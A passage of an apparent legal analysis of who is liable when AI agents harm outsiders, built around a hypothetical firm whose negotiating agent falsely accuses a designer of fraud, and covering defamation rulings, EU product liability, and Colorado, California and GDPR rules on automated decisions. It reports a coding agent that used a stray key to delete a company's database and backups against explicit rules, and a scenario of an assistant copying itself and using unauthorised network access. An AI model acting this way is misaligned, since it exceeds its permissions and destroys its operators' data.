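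She has no contract with Larkfield, so she can't use the contract rules that might help a supplier. If she sued for negligence in the United States or England, she would have to prove that Larkfield owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a kind of loss that courts compensate.

Courts in both countries usually refuse negligence damages for pure economic loss, which is lost money that does not follow from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. The exceptions, such as an English rule on careless job references, mostly protect people who already had some relationship with the defendant. German law is similar, because its main negligence provision protects interests such as health and property but not income as such. French law is more generous, since any fault that causes a loss can lead to damages.

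The agent's autonomy matters most when Nadia tries to show that Larkfield was careless, because nobody there wrote the sentence about fraud or could have predicted it. But she would need to show only that harm of this general kind was foreseeable, and companies have known for years that language models invent facts. She could then point to a precaution Larkfield skipped, such as a filter that holds back any message accusing someone of a crime. Courts have not yet settled which precautions a reasonable company takes. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which warns that precautions that seem adequate now may look careless once the industry has settled on firmer standards.

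Causation is difficult to prove because a model can answer the same message differently each time. Suppose an expert replays the conversation 1,000 times with Larkfield's real settings and 1,000 times with a stricter instruction. The accusation appears in 70 of the first set of runs and 40 of the second. The stricter instruction would have prevented 30 of every 70 accusations, or 43 percent, so a court that asks whether it would more likely than not have prevented the harm would rule against Nadia on this point. If the stricter instruction cut the number to 20, it would have prevented 71 percent, and she would succeed on this point. The expert can run the test only if Larkfield has kept the conversation and the instructions and the same version of the model is still available.

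### When the wrongdoer is software

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself took every care. If a human buyer at Larkfield had carelessly spread the rumour, Nadia could sue Larkfield for the buyer's carelessness without showing that Larkfield had trained or supervised the buyer badly. Larkfield could not avoid liability by proving that it had told its buyers not to gossip, because an employer is generally liable for the way an employee does an authorised job.

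But this doctrine requires someone to have committed a tort, and software can't commit one because it isn't a legal person. A court that wanted to help Nadia could treat the agent's emails as Larkfield's own acts, as the tribunal in *Moffatt* treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of its website. It could also ask whether a human who sent the same emails would have been liable. Frankfurt Kurnit expects US courts to ask whether the company authorised the agent's conduct. Larkfield would argue that it authorised the agent to bargain, not to make accusations. That argument fails when the buyer is human, and there is little reason for it to succeed here.

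German law helps the injured person less, even when a human employee caused the harm, because the employer can avoid this form of liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. If the same rule applied to an agent, the dispute would again be about Larkfield's testing.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants can't blame the harm on the AI itself if they built, altered or used the system, PYMNTS reports. Larkfield could still argue that it could not have foreseen the accusation, or that the workshops dropped Nadia for other reasons. If Larkfield had bought the agent, she might also sue the vendor for a defective design, and the contract between the two companies would not bind her.

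### Defamation

Defamation law suits Nadia's case best because it directly protects her reputation and lets her claim the income she lost because of the emails. She would generally have to show that Larkfield communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about her to someone else. Two private emails are enough to count as communication. If the agent had written only that there were better finishers, she would have no case, because that is an opinion.

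In the United States, Nadia would normally also have to show fault, which for a private person usually means at least negligence. A public figure must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Either is very hard to prove when a model produced the statement and no human saw it, so a famous furniture designer could lose a case that Nadia might win. The designer would be in a better position if she had told Larkfield about the error and its staff had let the agent repeat it, because she could then prove what the staff knew.

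The claimant lost in the best-known American ruling, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). A radio host sued over a ChatGPT response to a journalist, which stated that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court found that the journalist could not reasonably have taken this as fact, given OpenAI's warnings and what he already knew. It also found that the host had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered a loss. Nadia's case is stronger, because Larkfield's emails had no warning and the workshops believed them. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) mentions a similar case in Ontario, where the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

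### The Munich ruling on AI summaries

A German court has gone further than the American one. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishing companies in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Nobody buys these summaries, and the two companies had no part in producing them, so the companies' position was much like Nadia's.

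When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI summary that began with "yes" and linked the publishers to subscription traps and frequent changes of name. The AI had mixed in facts about other companies. The source it listed first, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers. The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, then asked for more information three weeks later. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text.

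German law lets the victim of such a statement demand that the person responsible stop, without proving fault. Ordinary search engines have to act only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation, because they merely point to other people's pages and can't check them all. The court refused to apply this exception to Google's AI summaries because the AI had composed new statements in its own words, some of which appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, alone controlled its algorithms, and could have compared each summary with its sources. The court also reasoned that people don't need such summaries to use the internet.

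Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that a statement readers can understand on its own creates liability even if they could disprove it with further research. It also noted that Google's position would leave victims without protection, because they could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusations.

LG München I granted the two publishers a remedy under general tort law that newer EU laws did not provide. The court found that data protection law did not apply because the publishers were companies, and that the AI Act only let them complain to a market surveillance authority.

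By the time of the ruling, Google's summary had changed. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the court still saw a risk that the AI would generate similar text again. If other courts agree, a company will not be able to end a case just by correcting one answer.

The ruling is an interim injunction, so it prevents future statements but does not compensate for past harm. Damages would require fault. Because these publishers had complained, the court left open whether Google had to check a summary before anyone complained. Google said it would appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026).

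Other German courts have reached similar results on different grounds. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes a Hamburg decision on a statement a chatbot made up, a Frankfurt decision that accepted such liability in principle, and a Hamm decision that may go to the Federal Court of Justice. A Berlin court was more cautious in a trademark case four days after the Munich ruling. According to SKW Schwarz, it held that summaries recommending cheap imitations of branded perfumes were not Google's own use of the brand names, partly because the text stayed close to the linked search results.

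Larkfield would find it harder than Google to deny that it made the agent's statements, because the agent writes in Larkfield's name and does not present its emails as a summary of other people's pages. But the publishers could see the false summaries by running a search, whereas Nadia will learn about the emails only if a workshop shows them to her.

### The FTC chairman's hammer

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 that he would resist the idea that agents "break loose" or have wills of their own, according to *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026). He said companies had announced that their agents had escaped control, but audit trails (records of what a system was told and what it did) showed that the agents had followed people's instructions. He compared agents to a hammer and said the man who wields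 it should face the consequences.

These remarks do not give Nadia a claim. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that no rule, statute or court decision backs them. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but individuals cannot sue under the statute that gives it this power. The remarks indicate how the agency may argue its own cases. The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*.

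Ferguson was answering a question about AI developers, but Hennis (2026) argues in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that Ferguson's reasoning extends to whoever gave the instruction, often a team at the company using the agent.

The hammer comparison works less well when an agent does something nobody told it to do. Brinsa describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent had trouble with a login, found a key to the company's cloud storage in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the main database and the backups in about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules PocketOS had given it, but the key allowed the deletion and the storage service did not require confirmation.

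PocketOS suggests that the access a company gives its agent is a better basis for responsibility than the instructions it gives. Larkfield never told its agent to accuse Nadia, but it did let the agent email her customers without review. That permission is easier to prove than an instruction, and it doesn't depend on how the agent came to write the accusation.

Laws that require intent are harder to apply. Zweifel-Keegan reports testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm that American hacking laws fit agents badly, because the main statute covers a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer. A company whose agent broke into a supplier's system might not have intended the break-in. An outsider who had to prove fraud by Larkfield would face a similar problem.

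### The EU's new product liability rules

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), the manufacturer of a defective product must pay for certain kinds of harm without proof of fault. As Hennis explains, the directive treats software as a product and AI system providers as manufacturers. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from that date. An agent that Larkfield first used in November would remain under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive covers software.

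The new directive's definition of a manufacturer expressly includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. Putting a product into service includes its first commercial use when nobody has placed it on the market. Larkfield therefore cannot avoid liability by keeping its agent in-house. If Larkfield buys an agent and substantially modifies it outside the vendor's control, Larkfield becomes the manufacturer once it puts the modified agent into service.

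The directive is much narrower about harm. Only natural persons can claim, for these kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

The table shows how these limits apply to things Larkfield's agents or a customer-service agent might do. In each covered case, the claimant would still need to show a defect.

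| What the agent does | Main harm | Is the harm of a covered kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a customer's family photos from her account | Loss of private data | Yes |
| Gives assembly advice, after which a cabinet falls on a customer | Injury | Yes, but Larkfield may argue that the advice is not a product |
| Rejects an applicant because of her age | Discrimination and a lost job | No |
| Charges a shopper €20 too much | Lost money | No |
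| Accuses Nadia of fraud | Lost work and reputation | No |
| Pushes a supplier company into a ruinous contract | A company's financial loss | No |

The cabinet case is uncertain because information is not a product under the directive. In 2021, the Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who had a skin reaction after following a newspaper column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A customer with a broken foot would argue that software which generates dangerous advice is itself defective. That argument is stronger than the newspaper reader's, but no court has yet ruled on it under the new directive.

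According to the directive's recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. But a person can claim money lost as a result of a covered harm, so the customer could claim the wages she missed while her foot healed. If Nadia developed a recognised depressive illness, that would be a covered injury, but she would still need to show that the agent lacked the safety people may reasonably expect.

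One reason to exclude economic losses from a rule that ignores fault is that ordinary hiring and competition cause them. If 300 people apply for ten jobs at Larkfield, 290 of them lose something, and Larkfield has usually done nothing wrong. A shop that cuts its prices also takes money from its rivals. Liability for every such loss would make both activities unaffordable, so liability has to depend on a wrong, such as discrimination or a false statement.

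Lost opportunities are also hard to value. If the ten jobs each paid €30,000 in the first year and all 300 applicants had equal chances, an applicant whom the agent wrongly excluded lost a one-in-thirty chance, worth €1,000. French courts can compensate a lost chance in this way, but few lawyers would take her case for €1,000. A court that requires proof that she would probably have got the job would award her nothing.

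These reasons do not explain why someone like Nadia should be outside the directive, since a false accusation of fraud is already a recognised wrong. The better explanation is that product liability law developed to deal with dangers like exploding bottles and faulty brakes, and the revised directive extended it to new products more than to new kinds of harm.

### Help with evidence, and the directive that failed

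The directive's rules on evidence are more favorable to claimants. If a claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use or did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.

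Another provision helps a claimant who, even after disclosure, faces excessive difficulty in proving her case because of its complexity, for example because nobody can explain why a model produced a particular output. If she shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes it and the manufacturer has to disprove it. The presumption would help with the replay problem in Nadia's case, but she can't use it because her loss is not covered.

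In 2022 the European Commission proposed similar help for claims like hers in an AI Liability Directive, which covered fault-based claims under national law. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. A court could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output if the claimant proved the fault, showed that it had probably influenced the output, and proved that the output had harmed her. The directive would not have created a new right to compensation or changed which losses each country compensates.

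A rejected job applicant could have used both parts of the directive. Nadia could have used only the presumption of causation, because an agent that bargains over chairs is not high-risk. For such systems, the presumption applied only if a court found causation excessively difficult to prove. Without the directive, both claimants depend on national rules of procedure. American courts let claimants demand internal documents once a case survives early dismissal, while most European courts allow much less. A claimant in Europe may therefore get better access to evidence if an agent deletes her photos than if it ends her career.

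### What an outsider can find out

None of these rules can help Nadia until she discovers that an agent wrote about her, what it wrote and who was using it. Engineers could design agents to make this easier, for example by giving each important action a reference number that an outsider could quote in a complaint, but they seldom describe doing so.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 46 research papers and 17 other public documents, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks, about systems that act on people's behalf. They recorded which functions a reader could clearly see in each document.

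| What a reader could see | Clearly visible in (of 63 documents) |
|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| A record of what it did | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A check before an important action | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action and get it reviewed | 1 |

Only one document included a clear way to challenge an action, and it was a general proposal for designing AI that people can contest, which did not describe an agent. Nearly half the documents showed effects on third parties, but they rarely included notice to those people, standing to object or a route to review. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that most records serve developers, who need to find out why a task failed. For example, a log might show that a booking agent cancelled a flight, while the second passenger on the booking receives no explanation or reference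 number.

The study cannot show how common such procedures are in practice. The researchers deliberately chose technically detailed documents, one person did most of the classification, and they report no check by an independent second coder. Researchers writing about how agents use tools also have little reason to describe a complaints office, and companies may have internal controls that they don't publish. But an unpublished procedure is of little use to Nadia, who does not work at Larkfield and cannot ask a colleague where to complain.

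Keeping more records would not solve this problem by itself. Shi and DiFranzo warn that extensive logs can expose private information without helping the people an agent affects. They propose showing an affected person only the action that concerned her, the authority for it, the organisation responsible and the available remedy. For Nadia, a reference number and a contact address at the bottom of each email might be enough, since a workshop could forward the email to her.

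### Why liability depends on tracing

The threat of damages makes a company more careful only if it expects to pay them. Suppose Larkfield's agent makes 50 false accusations a year and each costs its victim €2,000. A filter that costs €20,000 a year would stop 40 of them and save the victims €80,000, so it is worth having. But if only one victim in ten traces the accusation to Larkfield and wins, the filter saves Larkfield €8,000 in damages, and a company that counted only its own costs would not buy it. The filter would pay for itself only if at least one victim in four succeeded.

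In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use "thin" identity to mean the ability to connect each AI action to a human principal, which they regard as the minimum that liability needs. They imagine a person who lets an AI assistant improve her home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, FBI officers arrive because her network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that authorised the connection.

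Larkfield's case is simpler because the agent's emails come from Larkfield's address. Tracing the rumour would be harder if the agent had picked it up from a credit-checking agent at another firm, which had taken it from a third firm. But under defamation law, a person who repeats a false accusation is generally responsible for repeating it, so Nadia could sue Larkfield and leave it to recover the money from the other firms.

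### Employee, hazard or legal person?

One view is that a company should answer for an agent as it would for a human employee. Schneier, a security expert, argues that because a company is liable for errors in summaries by writers it hires, it should also be liable when AI writes them. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace careful staff with error-prone software. In a related argument from 2024, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin say that because AI systems have no intentions in the legal sense, courts should apply objective standards of reasonable conduct and hold the people and companies behind the systems responsible.

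In Nadia's case, this would replace the inquiry into testing and filters with the easier question of whether a human buyer who sent that email would have been liable. The comparison is less useful where no human does the same job. An agent that bargains with 300 workshops at once could check every name against a public register before mentioning it, so the standard for a busy human buyer may be too low for the agent. The comparison also would not help an outsider if a human could lawfully have caused the same loss.

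Strict liability would make the company pay even if it had taken reasonable care. With the filter in place, ten accusations a year would still get through. The ten victims would probably bear the €20,000 loss themselves under a negligence rule, whereas strict liability would shift it to Larkfield, which might then decide that its agent should discuss only prices and delivery dates. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed strict liability for the developers of advanced AI, mainly to reduce the risk of catastrophe. In 2020 the European Parliament suggested a rule closer to Nadia's case, which would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable for up to €1 million where significant non-material harm led to a verifiable economic loss. The Commission did not propose such a rule.

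The main objection to strict liability is cost. Schneier estimates that Google's AI Overviews produce 16,000 wrong summaries every second, assuming a 10 percent error rate and a summary for every search. The real number is certainly lower, and most errors harm nobody, but even a tiny share of harmful ones could make a free service too expensive to run. Strict liability would also need a list of the wrongs it covers, or Larkfield would owe money to the 290 applicants who didn't get a job. Strict liability therefore suits false statements much better than screening or pricing.

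Arbel and colleagues doubt that holding humans liable will be enough, because agents increasingly make decisions that no person reviews. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, owned by humans and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its legal acts would need a digital certificate linking the act to the A-corp and its owners. An A-corp that harmed people would lose money and computing power, so the systems running it would have a reason to prevent harm, even if they were not conscious and did not care about the law.

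Larkfield might exploit such a structure by putting its bargaining agent in an A-corp with €500 in the bank, so that Nadia would have to sue the A-corp instead of Larkfield. Arbel and colleagues would allow claims against owners who could reasonably have prevented the harm, but she would have to prove much the same carelessness as before. The European Parliament considered a similar idea, called "electronic persons", in 2017 and concluded in 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality. An A-corp would be most useful for an agent with no identifiable owner. Once Nadia has seen the emails, she knows whose agent it was, and the employee standard would let her sue a solvent company.

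## What changes when a law starts from the effect on a person?

If a law applies because a system influenced an important decision about someone, it doesn't matter who built the system or whether anyone sold it. Colorado's SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works this way. It will cover a screening agent that Larkfield built for itself and give rejected applicants a right to notice, an explanation and, within limits, a human review. It won't cover the price of a lamp, a contract with a supplier company or a false accusation in an email. California's privacy regulations and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also start from decisions about people, but a company can more easily avoid them by having a person review the software's output.

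### Which decisions count in Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or a recommendation, that is used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The act covers the technology if it materially influences a consequential decision. A company that does business in Colorado and uses covered technology is a deployer. None of these definitions depends on a sale. The EU AI Act, by contrast, uses effects on people mainly to sort systems by risk and, in recital 97, to limit an exception for in-house models.

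A consequential decision affects a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in one of seven fields:

- education
- jobs with an employer
- buying or renting a home in Colorado
- financial and lending services
- insurance
- health care
- essential government services and public benefits

A price can also be a consequential decision, but only if it is likely to limit, delay or effectively deny someone's access to one of these fields. Colorado's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, August 2026) gives the example of a landlord whose software sets a tenant's deposit at $2,500, when others have paid as little as $1,500 for a flat of the same size. The draft also counts instalment plans as a financial service, so Larkfield would need to comply if an agent decided who could pay for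 a sofa over twelve months. By contrast, the European Commission's draft guidelines leave it unclear whether credit for furniture is high-risk.

The act excludes advertising, product recommendations, fraud prevention and routine work such as scheduling. It also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. The act would not cover Larkfield's agent if it only turned each CV into a one-page summary, but it probably would if the agent added a score from 0 to 100.

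The people the act protects include employees, job applicants who live in Colorado, and anyone a company evaluates for an opportunity in the state. The forklift driver from Ohio would have no rights under the act when he applied for a job in Ohio. He probably would have rights if he applied to a Larkfield warehouse in Denver, although Larkfield could argue that the act excludes applicants from other states because it lists applicants who live in Colorado separately.

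The act normally treats a company that develops or sells covered technology as a "developer", which must give deployers documentation about the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. It exempts a company that builds a system for internal purposes and doesn't make it available to others. Larkfield, which built its own agent, would therefore have all of a deployer's duties but none of a developer's. The exemption is reasonable, since Larkfield would otherwise have to provide documentation to itself, but it also means that nobody has to record when the agent should not be used.

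### How much influence is enough

A system materially influences a decision if its output is more than a negligible factor and affects the outcome. The legislature let the attorney general specify the details, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two tests for comment.

Under the stricter test, which could be called the trifling test, an output is negligible only if its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental. An output with more impact than that still counts, even if other factors mattered far more. Under the alternative, a substantial-factor test, an output can be negligible if other, independent information played a significantly larger role.

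Under both tests, the output is presumed to be a material influence if it concerns the person, if the decision-maker saw it or the company used it to filter what she saw, and if the decision agreed with it. The law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) therefore advises employers to expect the act to cover any tool that ranks or scores people.

The tests differ mainly in how a company can rebut the presumption. Under the trifling test, good evidence would be that the recruiter recorded her own judgement before she saw the score, or never looked at it. Under the substantial-factor test, Larkfield could show that she independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the decision, understood it and had the authority to decide. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, this would be the easier test for companies to meet with today's tools and working practices. The department appears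 to have chosen it. In comments on the revised draft of 6 October for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, Crenshaw (2026) thanked the department for adopting it.

### What a rejected applicant receives

Larkfield must tell applicants that it uses an agent, and how they can learn more, before the agent influences a decision. A prominent notice beside the online application form is enough. Most of the act's protection comes after an "adverse outcome", such as a rejection. Within 30 days of the decision, Larkfield must describe in plain language the decision and the agent's role in it, and explain the applicant's rights. It must also offer a simple way to ask for the agent's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used.

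The August draft would make these explanations much more specific by requiring companies to give the principal reasons for the outcome. A company could cite an applicant's credit score and length of employment, but not just its "internal standards". If the reason was a score, the company would have to reveal the score. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant learns that software put her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. If the software inferred something about an applicant, such as his socioeconomic status from his work history and location, the company would have to identify the inference and the data behind it.

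Another provision of the August draft may matter most for agents built on language models. A deployer violates the act if it can't accurately explain the principal reasons for an adverse outcome. Larkfield therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody knows why the model gave an applicant 41 points. It would have to make the agent's reasons traceable or stop using it to reject people. However, a language model can easily write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached the score, and an applicant would struggle to tell that explanation from an accurate one.

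The act fits in-house agents badly in one respect. A deployer must provide details about the agent only to the extent that the developer gives it the necessary information, and Larkfield's own agent has no developer in the act's sense. Larkfield could therefore argue that it doesn't have to provide any details. A court would probably reject this argument, because the limit seems meant for companies that can't get the information from a vendor, and Larkfield already has it.

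After a rejection, the applicant can ask how to obtain and correct the personal data that Larkfield used. If the agent read twelve years of forklift experience as two, he can have that number corrected, but not his score, because the act excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction.

He would have to ask for "meaningful human review" to get the decision reconsidered. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence, such as the application itself, and not default to the agent's output. Larkfield owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If the agent rejects 4,000 applicants for Colorado jobs in a year, one in ten asks for a review and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 100 hours in total. A large retailer could hardly call that commercially unreasonable. But a review may come too late, because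 the explanation can arrive 30 days after the rejection and the act doesn't require Larkfield to keep the job open.

### Who enforces the act

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties, so an applicant who never receives a notice can't sue over it. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, he must give it 60 days to do so before going to court, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires in 2030.

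The legislature gave the department an extra $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. In New York City, staffing was a smaller problem than applicants not knowing they had anything to complain about. Colorado's notices should help with that. But 0.4 of an employee can't check many explanations, and few people will complain about a company that sends no notices.

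The act does not affect the right to sue for discrimination, and it makes such lawsuits slightly harder to defend against. Using automated technology is no defence. A court must divide fault between developer and deployer, but if Larkfield built the agent alone, it has nobody to share the fault with. A contract can't make a developer or deployer pay for the other's discrimination. A deployer must keep records for three years to show that it complied.

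### What Colorado dropped from its 2024 act

Colorado first passed a law of this type in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their systems. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the 2026 act omits all these duties.

The 2026 act is also harder to trigger. Under the 2024 act, an AI system's output was a "substantial factor" if it assisted a decision and was capable of changing the outcome. When a state working group proposed the new wording, "materially influence", in March 2026, Mondaq, a legal news service, described it as a higher bar.

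Both acts start from decisions about people, so PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is only partly right to describe the change as a shift from the technology to its real-world outcomes. The bigger change is that companies no longer have to look for harm before it happens. Larkfield will have to explain each rejection, but the new act won't require it to check whether its agent rejects older applicants more often than younger ones. An individual explanation rarely reveals such a pattern. A 52-year-old who learns that the agent marked him down for an employment gap can't see how it treated other applicants with the same gap.

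The new act passed quickly and with little opposition. According to the Colorado General Assembly's record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced the bill on 1 May, the Senate first passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

The attorney general must adopt the main rules by 1 January 2027. His office published a draft in August, revised it in October and held a hearing on 26 October. The act sets 1 January as its effective date without requiring the rules to be complete, although Davis Polk writes that they must be. If the rules were late, companies would have to follow the act's general wording.

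In April 2026, xAI sued to challenge Colorado's 2024 act, which the state has since replaced. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended as a result. The Colorado Attorney General's page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, gives 1 January 2027 as the start date and mentions no suspension, so a company would be unwise to rely on one.

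### Objections to the draft rules

Business groups think the rules cover too much and start too soon. At the October hearing, groups from technology, banking and other industries raised concerns about the tight timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Lenders had already called the act substantially broader than comparable laws in AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Pre-Rulemaking Comments* (2026). CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, warned that vague wording could discourage innovation and disrupt routine employment decisions.

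The attorney general's office answered the complaint about timing by promising to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw replies that the promise doesn't bind the office and that nobody has defined those words. He asks for at least twelve months after the final rules. That request is fair for duties that need engineering, such as tracing the origin of every piece of data, but much less convincing for a notice beside an application form.

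Crenshaw's best argument is against the presumption of influence. A trained recruiter may reach the same conclusion as the software for her own reasons, yet the draft presumes that the software influenced her. He says this confuses correlation with causation and penalises a tool for being accurate. A simple calculation supports him by showing that agreement is weak evidence of influence. Suppose the agent recommends rejecting 60 percent of applicants, and a recruiter who ignores it also rejects 60 percent. They would agree on 52 percent of applicants by chance, and on more if both judged applicants well.

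But a presumption only determines who must produce the evidence, and the company has nearly all of it. There is also good reason to suspect that the software influenced the recruiter, since people often followed biased recommendations in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. A company that wants to prove its recruiters judged independently can have them write down their judgement before they open the score, which takes a few seconds per application. An applicant has no comparable way to prove that a recruiter followed the software.

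The Chamber also objects to naming each source of personal data, including data brokers, courts and former employers, when the act mentions only "types, categories, and sources". A company with many vendors may not know where each item came from. But an applicant can't correct a mistake at a data broker if he learns only that the source was "a data broker". Crenshaw wants companies to disclose the data behind a score but not the score, because people could use scores to work out how a model operates. This risk seems real for fraud detection, which the act largely excludes, but small when a single applicant learns his own score.

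Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other groups asked for a wider definition of consequential decisions and for risk assessments before companies use a system. In October, EPIC called the draft a positive step but told the hearing that many of the rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility. Requiring risk assessments would restore part of what the legislature had just removed. The attorney general may implement and clarify the act, but a court might well decide that this power doesn't extend to restoring a duty the legislature took out.

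### How a recruiter takes the tool outside California's rules

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's act, but they are part of the state's privacy law and apply only to businesses it covers. To be covered, a business must have about $28 million in annual revenue, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado has no minimum size and also covers nonprofits. A furniture shop with 30 employees and $4 million in sales could therefore use a screening agent without following California's rules, but would have to follow Colorado's. Colorado's act also applies to some sets of data that California exempts (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

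California's rules also apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

Suppose Larkfield's agent scores 300 applicants in Sacramento and 300 in Denver. The same trained recruiter reads every application with the score beside it and makes the decision herself. In each city, she rejects a driver the agent scored at 41. California's rules don't apply, because she was properly involved. In Colorado, the presumption applies because she saw the score and her decision agreed with it. Larkfield would struggle to rebut the presumption under the trifling test, because the recruiter recorded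 no view before seeing the score, so the agent would probably remain within Colorado's act.

The October draft narrows this difference, because the substantial-factor test depends on much the same facts as California's definition. Larkfield could argue that the recruiter relied mainly on the application, knew the job and was free to disagree with the agent. But Larkfield would need evidence for each decision, whereas in California the regulator would presumably have to show that human involvement was missing.

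If the recruiter in each city reads only the 40 highest-scoring applications, a driver ranked 240th probably has rights in both states, because the agent's ranking meant that no person considered his application.

Where California's rules do apply, they require a more detailed notice in advance. A business must describe which categories of personal information affect the output, how it uses the output and what role a person plays. An applicant can later ask how the system processed his information and what output it produced. California also goes further than Colorado by requiring businesses to offer either an opt-out from automated decisions or an appeal to a person who can overturn them. But hiring tools that only assess a person's ability to do the job are exempt from this requirement if they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. Larkfield would probably claim this exemption.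 A rejected driver in Sacramento might then learn more about how the agent works than one in Denver, but only the driver in Denver could ask for a human review.

California's rules are wider in one respect that matters for bargaining, because they cover independent contractors' opportunities and earnings. Colorado's act covers only work that creates or may create an employment relationship. If an agent set the hourly rates of self-employed furniture fitters with no person involved, California's rules could protect the fitters, but Colorado's act would not.

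### The GDPR and two disputes over credit scores

The GDPR has restricted automated decisions in the EU since 2018. Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. When a company relies on the contract or on her consent, it must also let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

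These duties fall on whichever company decides why and how to use the personal data, so they apply to Larkfield whether it built or bought its agent. Rejecting a job applicant is a standard example of a significant effect. Larkfield's best defence would be that it receives so many applications that automated rejection is necessary before it can enter into any employment contract. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that such a volume of applications could sometimes justify automatic shortlisting.

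Article 22 doesn't cover a decision made by a person, because that decision isn't "solely" automated. According to the same guidelines, the person's review must be more than a token gesture, and they must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Court of Justice closed part of the remaining gap in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her credit score. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, called the details a trade secret and said that the decision was the bank's.

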